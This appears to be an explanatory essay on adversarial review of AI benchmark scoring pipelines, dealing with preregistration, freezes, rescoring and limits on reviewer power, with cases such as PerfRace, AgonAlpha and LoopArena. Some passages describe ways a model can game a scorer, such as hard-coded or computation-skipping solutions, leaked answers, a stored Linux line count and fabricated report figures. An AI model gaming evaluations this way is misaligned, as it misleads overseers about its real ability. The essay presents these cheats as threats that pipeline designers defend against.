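# Adversarial review of a verification pipeline before and after results: repair, disclosure and the risk of rescoring

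## Benchmarks, freezes and the order of events

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's answers. A verification pipeline, made up of software, models and people, checks the answers and decides which count as correct. When a developer reports that a model solves 70% of a benchmark, that figure depends on the pipeline as well as the model.

Most pipelines consist of tasks, an answer key, a scorer, exclusion rules and an analysis. The answer key holds the reference answers or, when the system has to do something on a computer instead of answering a question, the state in which it should leave the machine. The scorer compares each output with the key and gives a verdict. It can be a short program that compares two strings, a suite of software tests, a language model acting as a judge, or a human grader. Exclusion rules determine which outputs to leave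 out of the count, for example because the connection to the model broke off. The analysis then adds up the verdicts and usually compares one model with another.

Each part can be wrong, and scorers often go wrong in mundane ways. UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, gives two examples: a scorer may treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers, or "Yes." and "yes" as different answers. In both cases, a correct answer is marked wrong. Scorers also pass some wrong answers. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't detect either kind of error.

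### From development to repair

To produce a benchmark result, a team usually develops the tasks, answer key and scorer, then tries them out on a few outputs. Somebody reviews the pipeline before the team freezes it, runs the models and looks at the results. Somebody then reviews the pipeline again, often because a number looks odd, and this second review sometimes leads to a repair. Either review may be adversarial (also called a red-team review), meaning the reviewer tries to break the pipeline or the claim built on it.

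The freeze is the point after which any change to the tasks, answer key, scorer, exclusion rules or analysis must be recorded as a deviation. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a preprint on knowledge conflicts in language models, the team recorded the system, every baseline command, the data files, the scorer and the hypotheses for each external test in a file before it had any model output on that test, and then ran the test once. The file also contained cryptographic hashes, short codes that change when the files they were computed from change; a hash recorded at a stated time is called a seal.

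*norregel* (2026) is a benchmark of dated numeric values in Norwegian law. Its author had locked the plan for the fourth time when an audit by language-model agents, working under the author's direction, found four problems. The answer key was wrong for one item, the plan recommended one of its exclusion rules but did not require it, nobody could test some of the hypotheses without consulting the author, and the locked scorer could not handle certain answer formats. The author wrote an addendum with a second version of the scorer and then ran the models. The author committed the run protocol and the list of models at 16:30:44 UTC, the first log with benchmark items (a failed pilot attempt) starts ten seconds later, and the main runs began at 16:45:40. Eight dated amendments record changes made during and after the runs, and the author also lists thirteen deviations from the plan. One of them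 concerns the model list, which the addendum required the author to publish before any result. All of this is the author's own account, although the commit history is public.

A list of that kind is a deviation log, a dated record of every departure from the frozen protocol and its effect on the data. Entries may be added but not rewritten. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a preprint reporting four preregistered studies around a language model tuned for longevity research, adds a column stating what the team had seen of the study's outputs when it made each entry. This column is important because a scorer change that would be routine if nobody had seen any outputs is delicate if everybody had.

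*Don't Pick a Winner* relied on this distinction. The team froze its third test at 01:28 on 8 October 2026 and amended the plan at 23:02 the same day, after finding a measurement flaw in earlier tests. According to the paper, the team had by then looked at build statistics and job progress but had not read any answers, scores or output files from the third test. The amendment added a new scoring method and kept every original metric.

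### Two hundred tasks

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 tasks, each answered with a number or a short phrase. The team writes an answer key and an automatic scorer, asks a colleague to review both, and freezes everything. A model then answers all 200 tasks. The scorer passes 140 of the answers, and the team records a score of 70%.

A week later, a reviewer reads the answers that the scorer rejected and finds that some are correct. For example, the model had put a comma in a large number, and the scorer could not handle commas. Nobody on the team disputes that the answer key and these answers are right and that the scorer is wrong.

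The team must now decide what to report and whether it may change the scorer. If the colleague had noticed the comma problem before the freeze, the team would have fixed one line of code and nobody would have questioned it. A week later the fix is the same, but everyone involved knows the score and knows that accepting more answers can only raise it. The team may also want a higher score, for instance because it built the model. A reader who sees only the new score can't tell whether the team fixed a faulty scorer or searched for faults whose repair would raise the score.

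### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Other sciences faced this problem long before AI evaluation did, and they distinguish confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis on new observations, from exploratory analysis, which searches existing observations for ideas. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) call these prediction and postdiction and argue that science needs both. The harm comes from mistaking postdiction for prediction. For instance, a p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. It keeps that meaning only if we know how many tests the researcher ran or would have run, which may be impossible to determine for a post hoc analysis, one designed after the results were known.

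The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they know the outcomes, usually by depositing the plan in an independent registry. Nosek and colleagues conceded that the case for preregistration was mainly theoretical, with some correlational support, and that experiments had not yet shown that it makes findings more reproducible.

They also discuss what happens when the plan fails, using an invented researcher called Jolene who studies infants. Some of the infants fall asleep, which her plan does not cover. If Jolene has not yet seen the outcomes, she can document a new exclusion rule without weakening her test. If she has seen them, she should still report the change and her reasons, and her readers are much better placed than if she had never registered a plan. But the risk of bias is now higher, and reporting the change does not remove it. The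 200-task team, like Jolene in the second case, has already seen the outcomes.

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea to the chemist and logician Charles Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that one should put a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. In the mid-20th century the psychologist Adriaan de Groot called presenting an exploration as a genuine test a serious offence against the ethics of science. In medicine, a 1997 US law led to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had made trial registration a condition of publication.

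Registered Reports add peer review to the commitment. Reviewers judge the question, methods and analysis plan before the research takes place, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the protocol. Once the results are in, reviewers check that the authors followed it and that the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reopen the methods. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed something similar in 1966, and a parapsychology journal practised it from the 1970s until 1992, but the format entered mainstream journals only in 2013. In one comparison that Chambers and Tzavella cite, 56% of Registered Reports in psychology failed to confirm their first hypothesis, compared with 4% of ordinary articles. They warn against reading too much into the gap, because authors may bring riskier hypotheses to the format, and those who choose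 it may already be more careful.

The rule against reopening the methods keeps knowledge of the results from influencing how the methods are judged. It is less helpful when a team discovers a clear mistake in its method only after running it.

### Where the worry about hindsight comes from

*HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) named the best-known form of the worry, hypothesizing after the results are known. Kerr defined it as presenting a hypothesis informed by one's results as if one had held it all along. A blog post, *The Costs of HARKing*, compares this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn, paints targets around the holes and shows his friends how well he shoots. Kerr presented survey data suggesting that at least some forms of the practice were common and that many researchers disapproved of them. He suspected that the costs exceeded the benefits but treated the question as open, and it is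 still debated. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputed twelve costs that Kerr had proposed.

Kerr objects to a false account of when a hypothesis arose, but the problem Gelman and Loken (2013) describe in *The garden of forking paths* can arise without one. They write *y* for the data, φ for the choices that go into an analysis (which cases to exclude, how to code the answers, which comparison to make) and *T* for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes *T*(*y*; φ). A researcher who tries many versions and reports the best computes *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)), which is what people usually mean by fishing or p-hacking. Gelman and Loken think most researchers compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). These researchers run a single reasonable analysis, but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently.

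One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a study that reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers insisted that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But the researchers combined red and pink, when a pattern in either colour alone would also have fitted the theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Nine of the 24 women in one sample did not meet the study's own criterion for inclusion. The researchers may not have noticed that they were making choices at any of these points.

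The 200-task team faces the same forking-paths problem, with the model's outputs as *y* and the scoring rules as φ. It has found one real bug and proposes one sensible repair. But if the scorer had passed 190 answers instead of 140, a reviewer might well have distrusted the passes, read those, and found wrong answers among them. Hindsight fitting means choosing a rule or a repair, knowingly or not, because of its effect on results already seen. It can happen even when every repair is correct.

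The parallel is imperfect because Gelman and Loken were writing about significance tests in small, noisy psychology studies, and a benchmark score need not involve one. Anyone can also check whether "1,242" and "1242.00" are the same number, but not whether pink should count as red.

### Running code and cheap rescoring

AI evaluation makes the problem harder because much of the protocol is a running program, which can have bugs. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe the usual model of preregistration as "freeze, then execute" and point out that it makes no provision for a protocol that turns out to be defective. The team can either run a broken study or repair the protocol and appear to have changed the criteria to its own advantage.

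The evidence comes from a team's audit of three of its own studies, in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. Each of the three protocols needed exactly one repair. In one case, the simulation code altered the shared test data every time it scored a candidate, so each run contaminated the next and all candidates received identical scores. The program did not crash and the numbers looked plausible, but the team caught the defect in a trial run before collecting any data. Three cases from one research programme cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, but they do show that a study can have a careful written plan and still rely on code that measures nothing.

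Bugs can also cause large errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preprint on how test conditions affect measured safety, preregistered its hypotheses, main statistical model and scoring rubrics. During the evaluation, reading the raw responses next to their scores revealed that a faulty text-matching pattern had produced a spurious gap of 48 percentage points in one set of scores, and that a missing formatting step had pushed another score to an apparent 0%. Preregistering a rubric does not prevent or fix mistakes in the code that applies it, and a rule against changing the scorer after the first results would have left the 48-point gap in place.

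The other feature is how easy a second attempt is. Jolene cannot easily get her sleeping infants back into the laboratory, but a benchmark team normally keeps the model's outputs on disk and can rescore them, which means computing a new score from the same outputs with a changed scorer, answer key or exclusion rule. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, another page of the Inspect documentation, a single command rescores the outputs, and the user can name a different scorer in that command. This saves a lot of time and money because the model does not have to answer again. By default the software keeps the old scores next to the new ones, but the user can set it to replace them.

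New outputs are also easy to generate. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that preregistration protects a study only because the data do not exist when the researcher makes the commitment. A released language model is always available, so a researcher can run the whole analysis, look at the result, revise and run it again before registering anything. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, similarly argues that in behavioural experiments with AI agents as subjects, iteration takes so little effort, and norms for reporting it are so weak, that flexible choices are easy to exploit and hard to detect.

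Clinical trials have months or years between protocol and outcome, but a scoring run can finish in minutes, so even a team that means to do everything in order can finalize its rules too late. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a preprint on AI code review whose team audited its own records, reports a scoring run that began at 00:03:07 and ended at 00:07:58. The team put the last seal on one document of scoring rules at 00:07:24, about four minutes into the run, when it had already scored seven of the eight units. It concludes that it cannot claim to have fixed those rules before seeing results, but that there is also no evidence it adjusted them afterward to fit. The document had in fact predicted an error rate of at least 2.7%, and the measured rate was 1.1%.

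Researchers have proposed three main responses to cases like the 200 tasks. The team can keep the frozen 70% as the official result and report the scorer's error beside it. It can correct the scorer, rescore the stored outputs and publish both the old and corrected figures. Or it can repair the pipeline and base its claim on results from tasks, runs or models that nobody had seen when the team designed the repair.

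## Adversarial review before and after the results

A reviewer who examines the pipeline before the results are in has the tasks, the answer key and the scorer, but hardly any outputs. They can demand almost any change, since nobody yet knows whose score it would raise. Once the results are in, a reviewer can read everything the models wrote and may find faults that nobody had imagined. But by then everyone can work out how each proposed change would affect the score, so there is a case for giving the later reviewer less power, even though they know more.

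### Attacking the scorer before the freeze

Before the freeze, the reviewer looks for ways a model could get a high score without earning it. The model may be able to open a file that contains the answers, or a program that skips the work may still pass. The reviewer also looks for infeasible settings, such as a time limit too short for the scorer to finish or a sample too small for the planned test ever to give a positive result. The scorer may also be unable to handle some of the answers it will have to judge, a fault that the audit of *norregel* found in time.

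*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually explicit review procedure. The paper is mainly about an agent that rewrites its own tools while it works, but the team also built a benchmark called PerfRace to test the agent. In each of its 100 tasks, a model has to make a real software project run faster without breaking it. The score is the speedup over the original, or zero if the output is wrong. Such a benchmark encourages cheating, because a model can gain the most speed by skipping the computation.

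A language-model agent builds each task, and a human has to approve it at three points. The human first judges whether the workload resembles something real users do. The second approval is for reliability, which requires repeated runs to give the same verdict and nearly the same timing, and the scorer to finish within 20 minutes. The third is for integrity, which the agent tests by submitting solutions that are deliberately wrong, incomplete or hard-coded, and by searching the test environment for leaked answers.

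An attack counts only if an invalid solution, materially different from the others, reaches the final scorer. If an attack succeeds, the team hardens the scorer, replays the same attack and records the new verdict. If the repair affects the workload, the measurement or the way the scorer runs, the human has to approve reliability again. This rule seems sensible, since a fix that blocks a cheat can easily disturb the timing that the human already approved.

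In one task, the workload is to count the lines of source code in all of Linux. The attacking agent replaced the counting program with one that returned the stored result for Linux. The replacement passed on this workload, which a model can see, but failed when the scorer ran it on a second project.

All 100 tasks were attacked, and the attacks covered six classes, from empty solutions to tampering with the tests. Only 40 tasks are listed with two or more attacks. The other 60 are listed with one, but Tan and colleagues also entered one wherever they couldn't recover the exact count. The team rejected 139 of its 239 candidate tasks, none at the integrity stage. Perhaps every successful attack led to a repair, or perhaps the attacks were too weak. The agent that attacked each task had also built it, and a model under evaluation later gets four hours per run to look for something the builder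 missed.

### Planted faults and known answers

Attacks of this sort show whether a scorer rejects bad work. A scorer that rejected everything would do very well on them, so the reviewer also needs work that the scorer should accept. Both kinds of work are known-answer controls, meaning the reviewer knows the right verdict in advance and runs them through the scorer like any other output.

*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, the preprint on AI code review whose team audited its own records, tested its pipelines by planting defects in the code under review and tested its scorer by mixing fabricated claims about the code into the scorer's input. The team registered the scorer test beforehand and tried to make the fabricated claims about as hard to judge as the real ones. The scorer rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of the 12 real ones.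 The paper reports zero false rejections, so the twelfth real claim apparently received some verdict short of rejection.

The team needed this test because its scorer had found no errors among 178 claims from one of the pipelines. A scorer that lets everything through would produce the same figure. The controls make that explanation less likely, but there were only twelve. A scorer that misses a quarter of all fabrications would still catch all twelve about 3% of the time (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03). The paper therefore gives a 95% lower bound of 75%, which matches the usual approximation 1 − 3/*n* for a test with *n* trials and no failures. The scorer also did better than the team's sealed prediction, which was that it would tell real claims from fabricated ones 40% to 75% of the time.

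The easiest known-answer test for a scorer is an empty output. It takes no expertise to know that an empty output contains no claims, but someone has to check how the scorer handles it. Earlier in the same project, people scoring outputs by hand recorded claims on four runs in which the pipeline had returned nothing: three claims on one run and one on each of the others. The team rebuilt the scorer and measured everything again.

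Controls only cover faults that somebody thought of. The colleague who reviewed the 200-task benchmark could have fed its scorer fifty correct answers and fifty wrong ones, and still missed the bug if none of the correct answers contained a comma. Real outputs are more varied than the test answers a reviewer is likely to invent, so a second review is worth doing even when the first was thorough.

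### A pilot study that failed its review

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) gives the fullest account of an adversarial review after the results, which he commissioned of his own work. He studied an agent, built on a language model, that tests software for security holes. Ordinary code around the model limits what it may do and report. A second model, the verifier, checks each finding before it goes into the report.

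Moutesidis's pilot consisted of 15 runs against a training application with deliberate security holes. Three runs used the complete system, and the other twelve were split evenly among four reduced versions. Each reduced version lacked one control: the verifier stage, the memory, the declaration of permitted targets, or a further checking step. Moutesidis wrote the rules for judging the findings after inspecting the runs, and he described the main comparison as "clean" in his write-up. He then told a language model to review the pilot and try to refute the result rather than polish it, and the central claims failed on four grounds.

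The worst problem was the grader. The write-up had described its judgments as "analyst-level", but they came from a keyword classifier with eight branches, tuned on the exact titles of the findings in these 15 runs. Anything that matched no branch counted as false. In 7 of the 15 runs, the system's own severity log counted a finding as real while the classifier counted a finding with the same title as false, and nobody had recorded a reason for either verdict. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the scoring rules φ depended directly on the data *y*. Applying the rules carefully could not have made the precision figures reliable, because the rules had never been tested on findings that their author hadn't already seen.

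The next claim in the write-up to fail was that the verifier's benefit persisted under blinding, when a model graded the findings without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Moutesidis had also changed how the findings were packaged for the grader. The early packets contained only a readable summary of each finding, so the grader marked some findings false because their proof was in a different field. Once the packets included all the evidence, the complete system moved from the worst score in the pilot to the best, while the verdicts on the version without a verifier did not change.

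This is the 200-task problem in a real study. The repair was correct, but it came after the results and moved them in the direction Moutesidis wanted. He disclosed the repair and declined to treat the new ranking as evidence, reasoning that the instrument was not yet trustworthy when it produced that ranking.

The review also included a calculation missing from the write-up. All three runs of the complete system had scored higher than all three runs without the verifier. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three highest scores in the same group, so two identical systems would show a perfect separation one time in ten. Five versions make ten pairs, so chance alone should produce about one perfect separation in the pilot, which is how many it had.

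The fourth ground concerned the version without the further checking step. Its prompt described the model's task as reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment. Psychologists call such a cue a demand characteristic. Participants who know they are in an experiment may behave as they think the experimenter expects. This version had produced a counterintuitive result, and Moutesidis no longer uses it as evidence.

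The reviewer also corrected a safety figure. The pilot had included a canary, a monitored machine outside the permitted targets that the agent should never contact, and the write-up reported zero contacts in 15 of 15 runs. Nobody had measured contacts in the first run of the complete system, so the correct figure is zero contacts in 14 measured runs. The change is small, but the error matters because recording a missing measurement as zero always makes a system look safer.

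The results that survived review did not depend on anyone's judgment of the findings. All 15 runs finished, and their logs revealed five reproducible defects in the code. One defect was in the switch meant to turn off the system's memory. The switch stopped the system from storing new memories but not from reading old ones, so a study arm labelled "memory off" received a full history of every previous run.

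Moutesidis now treats the pilot as a way of finding defects, and he used the review as a list of requirements for a new, preregistered study. Anyone who had read the prompt or counted the possible orderings of six runs could have raised some of the problems before the first run. The packaging fault was much harder to foresee, because both parts of the software worked as intended and the error only appeared when real findings passed through both. This account comes from Moutesidis alone, and we have no outside check on whether his reviewer missed anything.

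### Good verdicts, wrong statistics

A study's main result can be wrong even if its scorer passes its controls. In the code-review study, each of four pipelines examined eight pieces of code three times, for 24 runs per pipeline. A pipeline that reviewed the code twice found the planted defect in 22 runs, compared with 14 for one that reviewed it once (*p* = 0.017). Another two-pass pipeline beat an outside tool by 18 to 9 (*p* = 0.019). Both results were publishable by the usual threshold of 0.05.

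Both calculations assume 24 independent runs. But a pipeline that finds a defect once will often find it again in the same code, and all three runs agreed in 21 of the 32 combinations of code and pipeline. Each pipeline therefore had closer to eight independent observations than 24. The team repeated the test using each piece of code as a single unit and considering all 2⁸ = 256 ways of swapping the two pipelines' results within each piece. The *p*-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109.

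The first of these is easy to check by hand. The two-pass pipeline did better on five pieces of code, worse on none, and tied on the rest. If the pipelines were equally good, each of those five could have gone either way, which makes 32 equally likely patterns. One pipeline wins all five in two of those patterns, so the *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. That misses the threshold, which would have taken at least six wins and no losses. After the team corrected for making four comparisons, the smallest *p*-value was 0.25.

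*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* concludes that its design could not have detected a moderate benefit from a second look, so a second look may still be useful. The team estimates that detecting such a benefit would take 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more repetitions on the same eight would not help. Two of its pipelines used identical stored prompts in the first round but found 15 and 20 defects out of 24, so chance variation between runs could easily be larger than the effect. The paper still claims that the second look never lost a defect that the first had found.

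This correction was less risky than a change to the scorer because it altered no verdict, and anyone with the counts for each piece of code can repeat it. The reason for it, that three runs on the same code are related, was part of the design before any data existed. The correction also went against the team's own draft, which had assumed the runs were independent. It is therefore unlikely that the team chose it in hindsight to favour its results, although a reviewer who gets credit for breaking results might be tempted to weaken them.

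A reviewer could have done the same calculation before the first run, as with the pilot's groups of three. Sample size and the unit of analysis belong in the first review, when a team can still add cases.

### How much power a reviewer should have

Before the freeze, there is little reason to limit a reviewer's power. If a shortcut earns a valid score, the reviewer should be able to stop the launch until someone closes it. After the results, a reviewer who is allowed to change scores faces the same temptation as the team, and recent projects have limited that power in different ways.

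Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgonAlpha*, built a system in which one language model invents formulas for picking stocks and another reviews them. An outside trading platform calculates how well each formula performs, so neither model has to grade it. The inventing model freezes a report on its search before the reviewer sees it. The reviewer runs on a different model and starts with a fresh context, and its only task is to find grounds for rejection. It may rerun any simulation.

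A score can change only if fabrication is verified, and then only to zero. Fabrication here includes invented records, formulas that don't match what the platform evaluated, and formulas that use information from the future. The reviewer may also object that a term has an implausible sign, that nobody has explained an odd constant, or that the best year was more than five times as good as the worst. These objections stay attached to the report only as warnings.

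The reviewer set the score to zero in two of the 24 audited reports. One contained figures copied from a different candidate. In the other, the mechanism described in the text did not match the operation in the formula. Another eleven reports include warnings about risks such as redundancy or dependence on particular market conditions.

Ye and colleagues justify the reviewer's narrow power by citing earlier work in which language models were close to random at judging the quality of such formulas. Comparing a report with the platform's records is easier, and other people can repeat it. I think this is a good reason for the limit, although the second intervention shows that the boundary is not perfectly clear, because deciding whether a description fits a formula takes some interpretation. Two interventions are also not enough to estimate how many fabrications the reviewer missed. For that,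 the team would have to plant some fabrications and count how many the reviewer caught.

The reviewer used to warn repeatedly, after the results, about formulas that nearly duplicated existing ones. The team later turned this warning into a fixed correlation threshold of 0.85, which the inventing model applies to all its candidates before it ranks them, and so before there are any results.

Even a narrow veto can do damage that nobody notices. The code-review preprint makes this point about any pipeline that discards some of its output. Such a pipeline reports

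error rate = (wrong items kept) / (items kept).

When a reviewer discards an item, it drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the reported error rate. The rate therefore doesn't reflect sound results that were wrongly discarded, and people who use the results later never learn that those items existed. Reviewers who can remove items need to keep a record of what they removed. The AgonAlpha release includes every report as it stood before and after review.

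In *The Fly That Stopped*, Moutesidis (2026), who also ran the pilot, tests a scheduler meant to stop a security-testing agent from repeating itself. A reviewer countersigns each freeze before the runs, and afterwards recalculates the results from the raw data and files objections in order of severity. Each objection gets a written answer. The builder and the reviewer both write down their predictions before each round of work, and the project keeps the ones that turn out wrong.

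The project also logs the reviewer's errors next to the builder's. Several of these errors led to standing rules, including one that says comparing two versions of a file can locate a change but cannot verify it. The log is useful because it gives readers at least some basis for deciding how far to trust the reviewer, which a list of successful objections would not.

The final experiment was planned with ten targets, but two jammed the test software and were excluded under a checklist fixed in advance. According to the project's record, the decision to exclude them did not depend on the outcomes, and the reviewer approved it before anyone inspected the results. The scheduler repeated itself less than the baseline on six of the remaining eight targets and tied on two (*p* = 0.0156). The frozen analysis program was still set up for ten targets and returned the verdict "incomplete_pairs".

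Moutesidis left that verdict in place and reported the result for eight targets alongside it. The record also lists the *p*-value as never computed, although the saved output contains one, and nobody has yet ratified the memo meant to settle the matter. Two roles and a signature did not keep the record free of mistakes, but they made the mistakes visible to readers.

These cases suggest that, after the results, a reviewer should be able to recalculate anything, insist on disclosure, and block claims the data can't support. Replacing the old score is different, because someone has to choose the new rule while looking at its effect. Setting a score to zero for fabrication mostly avoids this problem, because the rule existed beforehand and other people can check the evidence.

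### Reviewers make mistakes too

One objection to adversarial review is that a review is itself a measurement, with its own bugs. A faulty review can be worse than none, because people stop looking for errors once a reviewer has approved something. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) make this argument in *Auditing the Audit*, drawing on mistakes in their own work.

The researchers audited five safety benchmarks with two small open models, using 200 items from each benchmark. They edited the questions in controlled ways. Rewording a question should leave the score roughly unchanged, while changing its meaning should usually change the score. They describe five kinds of failure that they encountered themselves, none of which a reader could have spotted in the reported numbers.

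In one case, a formatting edit never reached the scorer. The edit changed a field that the older software read, but the new scorer built its prompts without that field, so on two benchmarks 100% of the edited prompts were identical to the originals. When the team checked the edits against the older software, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts were identical. A reviewer who checked the edits only against the older software would have found almost nothing wrong.

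In another case, a text-matching pattern extracted an answer from only 44% of one model's responses, and the pipeline marked the other 56% incorrect. The audit also calculated uncertainty as if the original and edited questions were independent samples, although they came in pairs. This overstated the uncertainty, whereas the code-review team's mistake had understated it. Another flaw was that the audit's main ratio gives higher scores to models that change their answers when the meaning changes. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, a fair model should keep its answers the same under such edits, so it would score poorly.

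The remaining kind of failure is scoring that departs from a benchmark's intended method. Li and colleagues introduced one such failure during a repair. While fixing the edits that never reached the scorer, they wrote code that retrieved only a list of the model's most probable next tokens, the small units of text a language model produces. If none of the possible answers were on that list, the scorer treated them all as impossible. The measured effect of rewording then became exactly zero, which looks like perfect stability. They noticed the error only because they read the underlying probabilities after a rerun.

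They therefore propose that anyone who repairs a scorer should inspect its raw outputs again and write a test aimed at the repair. This is one of six checks that a result must pass before they would call it confirmatory. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks existed only as proposals. The study doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a competent team can break an audit while repairing it, which supports PerfRace's rule of replaying the attack and reopening earlier approvals.

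One could test reviewers in the same way as scorers, by planting a few faults in a study and counting how many they report, then giving them a sound study and counting the false alarms. A reviewer told to break the result might raise quite a few false alarms.

### Reviewers from the same model family

When one language model reviews another's work, the two may share blind spots. Moutesidis warns that the errors of builder and reviewer may be correlated in his own research, where models from a single family ran the security tests, graded the findings, and found and repaired the defects, all under one operator. In *The Fly That Stopped*, an "independent" check means only that a separate AI-assisted session performed it under his direction. The records don't fully list the models involved, so he doesn't claim that a different family replicated anything.

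The pilot shows that such a reviewer can still find serious faults. We can't tell from it how many faults the reviewer missed, and a shared blind spot would hide those faults.

Using a different model, as AgonAlpha does, may help less than expected. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* cites a finding that models from different families also make correlated errors, because the same items are difficult for all of them, though the paper marks the quotation as unverified. It also cites a comparison in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% for independent sources. I would not put much weight on these figures because they are second-hand.

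With the packaging fault in the pilot, however, access to different evidence also mattered more than a different reviewer would have. The grader marked sound findings as false because the packets left out the proof. A model from another company would have received the same packets and probably made the same mistake, and a human might have too. Moutesidis discovered the fault by comparing the verdicts with a separate log.

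Whether it matters which company trained the reviewer also depends on the kind of objection. It made no difference when the pilot's reviewer pointed out that 14 runs, not 15, had measurements, because anyone can count the runs. Whether a reported security hole is real is harder for an outsider to verify, so a shared blind spot could go unnoticed for a long time. In his later study, Moutesidis registered a human check for judgments of this second kind, in which people grade the same findings without knowing which version of the system produced them. The check was still pending when he wrote the paper.

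## The case for leaving a frozen score alone

On the strict view, the 200-task team should publish 70% and state next to it that the scorer can't handle commas. Someone who reviews the pipeline after the results are in may read every output, repeat every calculation and publish any flaw they find, but nobody may replace the 70% with a figure from a changed scorer, even if the change is sensible.

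Someone who holds this view can agree that the comma bug is a bug and still object to how a replacement score is produced. Somebody has to decide which outputs to reread, which faults to repair and when to stop looking, and they make each decision knowing the current score and usually guessing how it will change. The frozen 70% contains the scorer's mistakes, but nobody chose those mistakes for their effect on this model. The rule also gives the team a reason to have its scorer attacked before the freeze, since it can't repair the scorer afterwards.

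### Projects that forbid rescoring

Chen and colleagues, who audited three of their own studies, draw what they call a red line. Once a study has data, nobody may change its criteria, thresholds or scoring, even if they record the change openly. They still allow some other repairs. One of the studies crashed after it had written 37 pairs of test cases to disk. The team fixed the crash and kept the 37 pairs because it could show, with a check any reader can rerun, that the fault had not affected them. They argue that a scoring fault can't be handled this way, because if a program measured the wrong thing from the start, no check on individual cases can show that the data are sound.

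They call this part of the argument a conjecture, because none of the three studies had a scoring fault that was discovered after the data were in. The closest example was a separate analysis across the studies, which sorted cases into quartiles by the size of a positive margin and had no sensible way to treat cases without any gain. They changed the sorting rule and declared the change before rerunning the analysis. They concede that the red line would have prohibited the same change inside one of the studies.

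The argument also fits those studies better than it fits the 200 tasks. The model's answers are still on disk, and anyone can see that "1,242" matches the key, so other people can easily verify this scoring repair. If the strict view depended on scoring repairs being unverifiable, it wouldn't apply here. The worry about selection is a better reason for the strict view, because it applies even when every repair is correct.

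*LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule in a benchmark that measures how well one model can direct another that does the coding. In 160 of its questions, a model reads a progress report on a coding job and chooses the best of four instructions to send next. The team fixes the four instructions and their order, then has the coding model carry out each one from the same starting point, under two schedules set in advance. An instruction is the right answer only if it wins under both schedules. To win, it must lead to a finished task, with ties broken by the number of further rounds of direction and then by the number of coding steps. If the schedules disagree, or either has no single winner, the team discards the question rather than rewriting the instructions.

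Models and human experts then audit the frozen questions for clarity, leaked information and implausible options. They can't change the options, the answer or whether a question counts. An expert who is certain that another instruction was better can say so, but this doesn't change the answer.

The published scores give some idea of this rule's drawbacks and of what it prevents. On the 67 questions drawn from one of the three sources, the six models tested scored between 27% and 34%, when guessing would give 25%. On the other 93, they scored between 54% and 87%. The 67 may just be harder, but some of their answer keys might also be the result of luck. If four instructions were equally good and each schedule picked a winner at random, the two schedules would still agree a quarter of the time, and the question would be kept.

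A reviewer could reasonably want to drop all 67 questions, but doing so would widen GPT-5.5's lead from about one percentage point to about 7.5, because GPT-5.5 did worse on them than any other model. Anyone who proposes dropping them now can work this out from the published table. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues follow, the write-up can mention the suspicion about these questions, but they stay in the score.

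*LocusRL* (2026), a preprint on language models in competitive games, keeps review and scoring separate in the same way. A model's frozen scores for 60 game positions agreed with a revised set of reference labels in 37 cases. An AI-assisted review later accepted all 60, but the reviewer had seen the computed evidence, so the paper still reports agreement as 37 out of 60.

*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, has a milder rule. Its grading rubric has been frozen since 16 July 2026, and any change requires a new version and a fresh audit of the affected runs. This prevents silent changes, but people who know the results can still decide what goes into the new version.

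### Checking only the failures

Suppose the reviewer of the 200 tasks reads the 60 answers the scorer rejected and finds six correct. The corrected score is 146 out of 200, or 73%. If the reviewer also reads the 140 answers that passed and finds five wrong, the score falls to 141, or 70.5%. These counts are invented, and the example assumes that every answer is plainly right or wrong and that the reviewer never errs.

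| Verdicts checked | Errors found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 140/200 = 70% |
| The 60 failures | 6 correct answers rejected | 146/200 = 73% |
| The 140 passes | 5 wrong answers passed | 135/200 = 67.5% |
| All 200 | Both | 141/200 = 70.5% |

By checking only the failures, a perfectly accurate reviewer has moved the score from half a point too low to two and a half points too high. In general, let *a* be the number of correct answers rejected and *b* the number of wrong answers passed. The frozen score is off by |*a* − *b*| tasks, and the score after a review of only the failures is off by *b*. That review therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if *a* is more than twice *b*, and nobody can know that without checking at least some of the passes.

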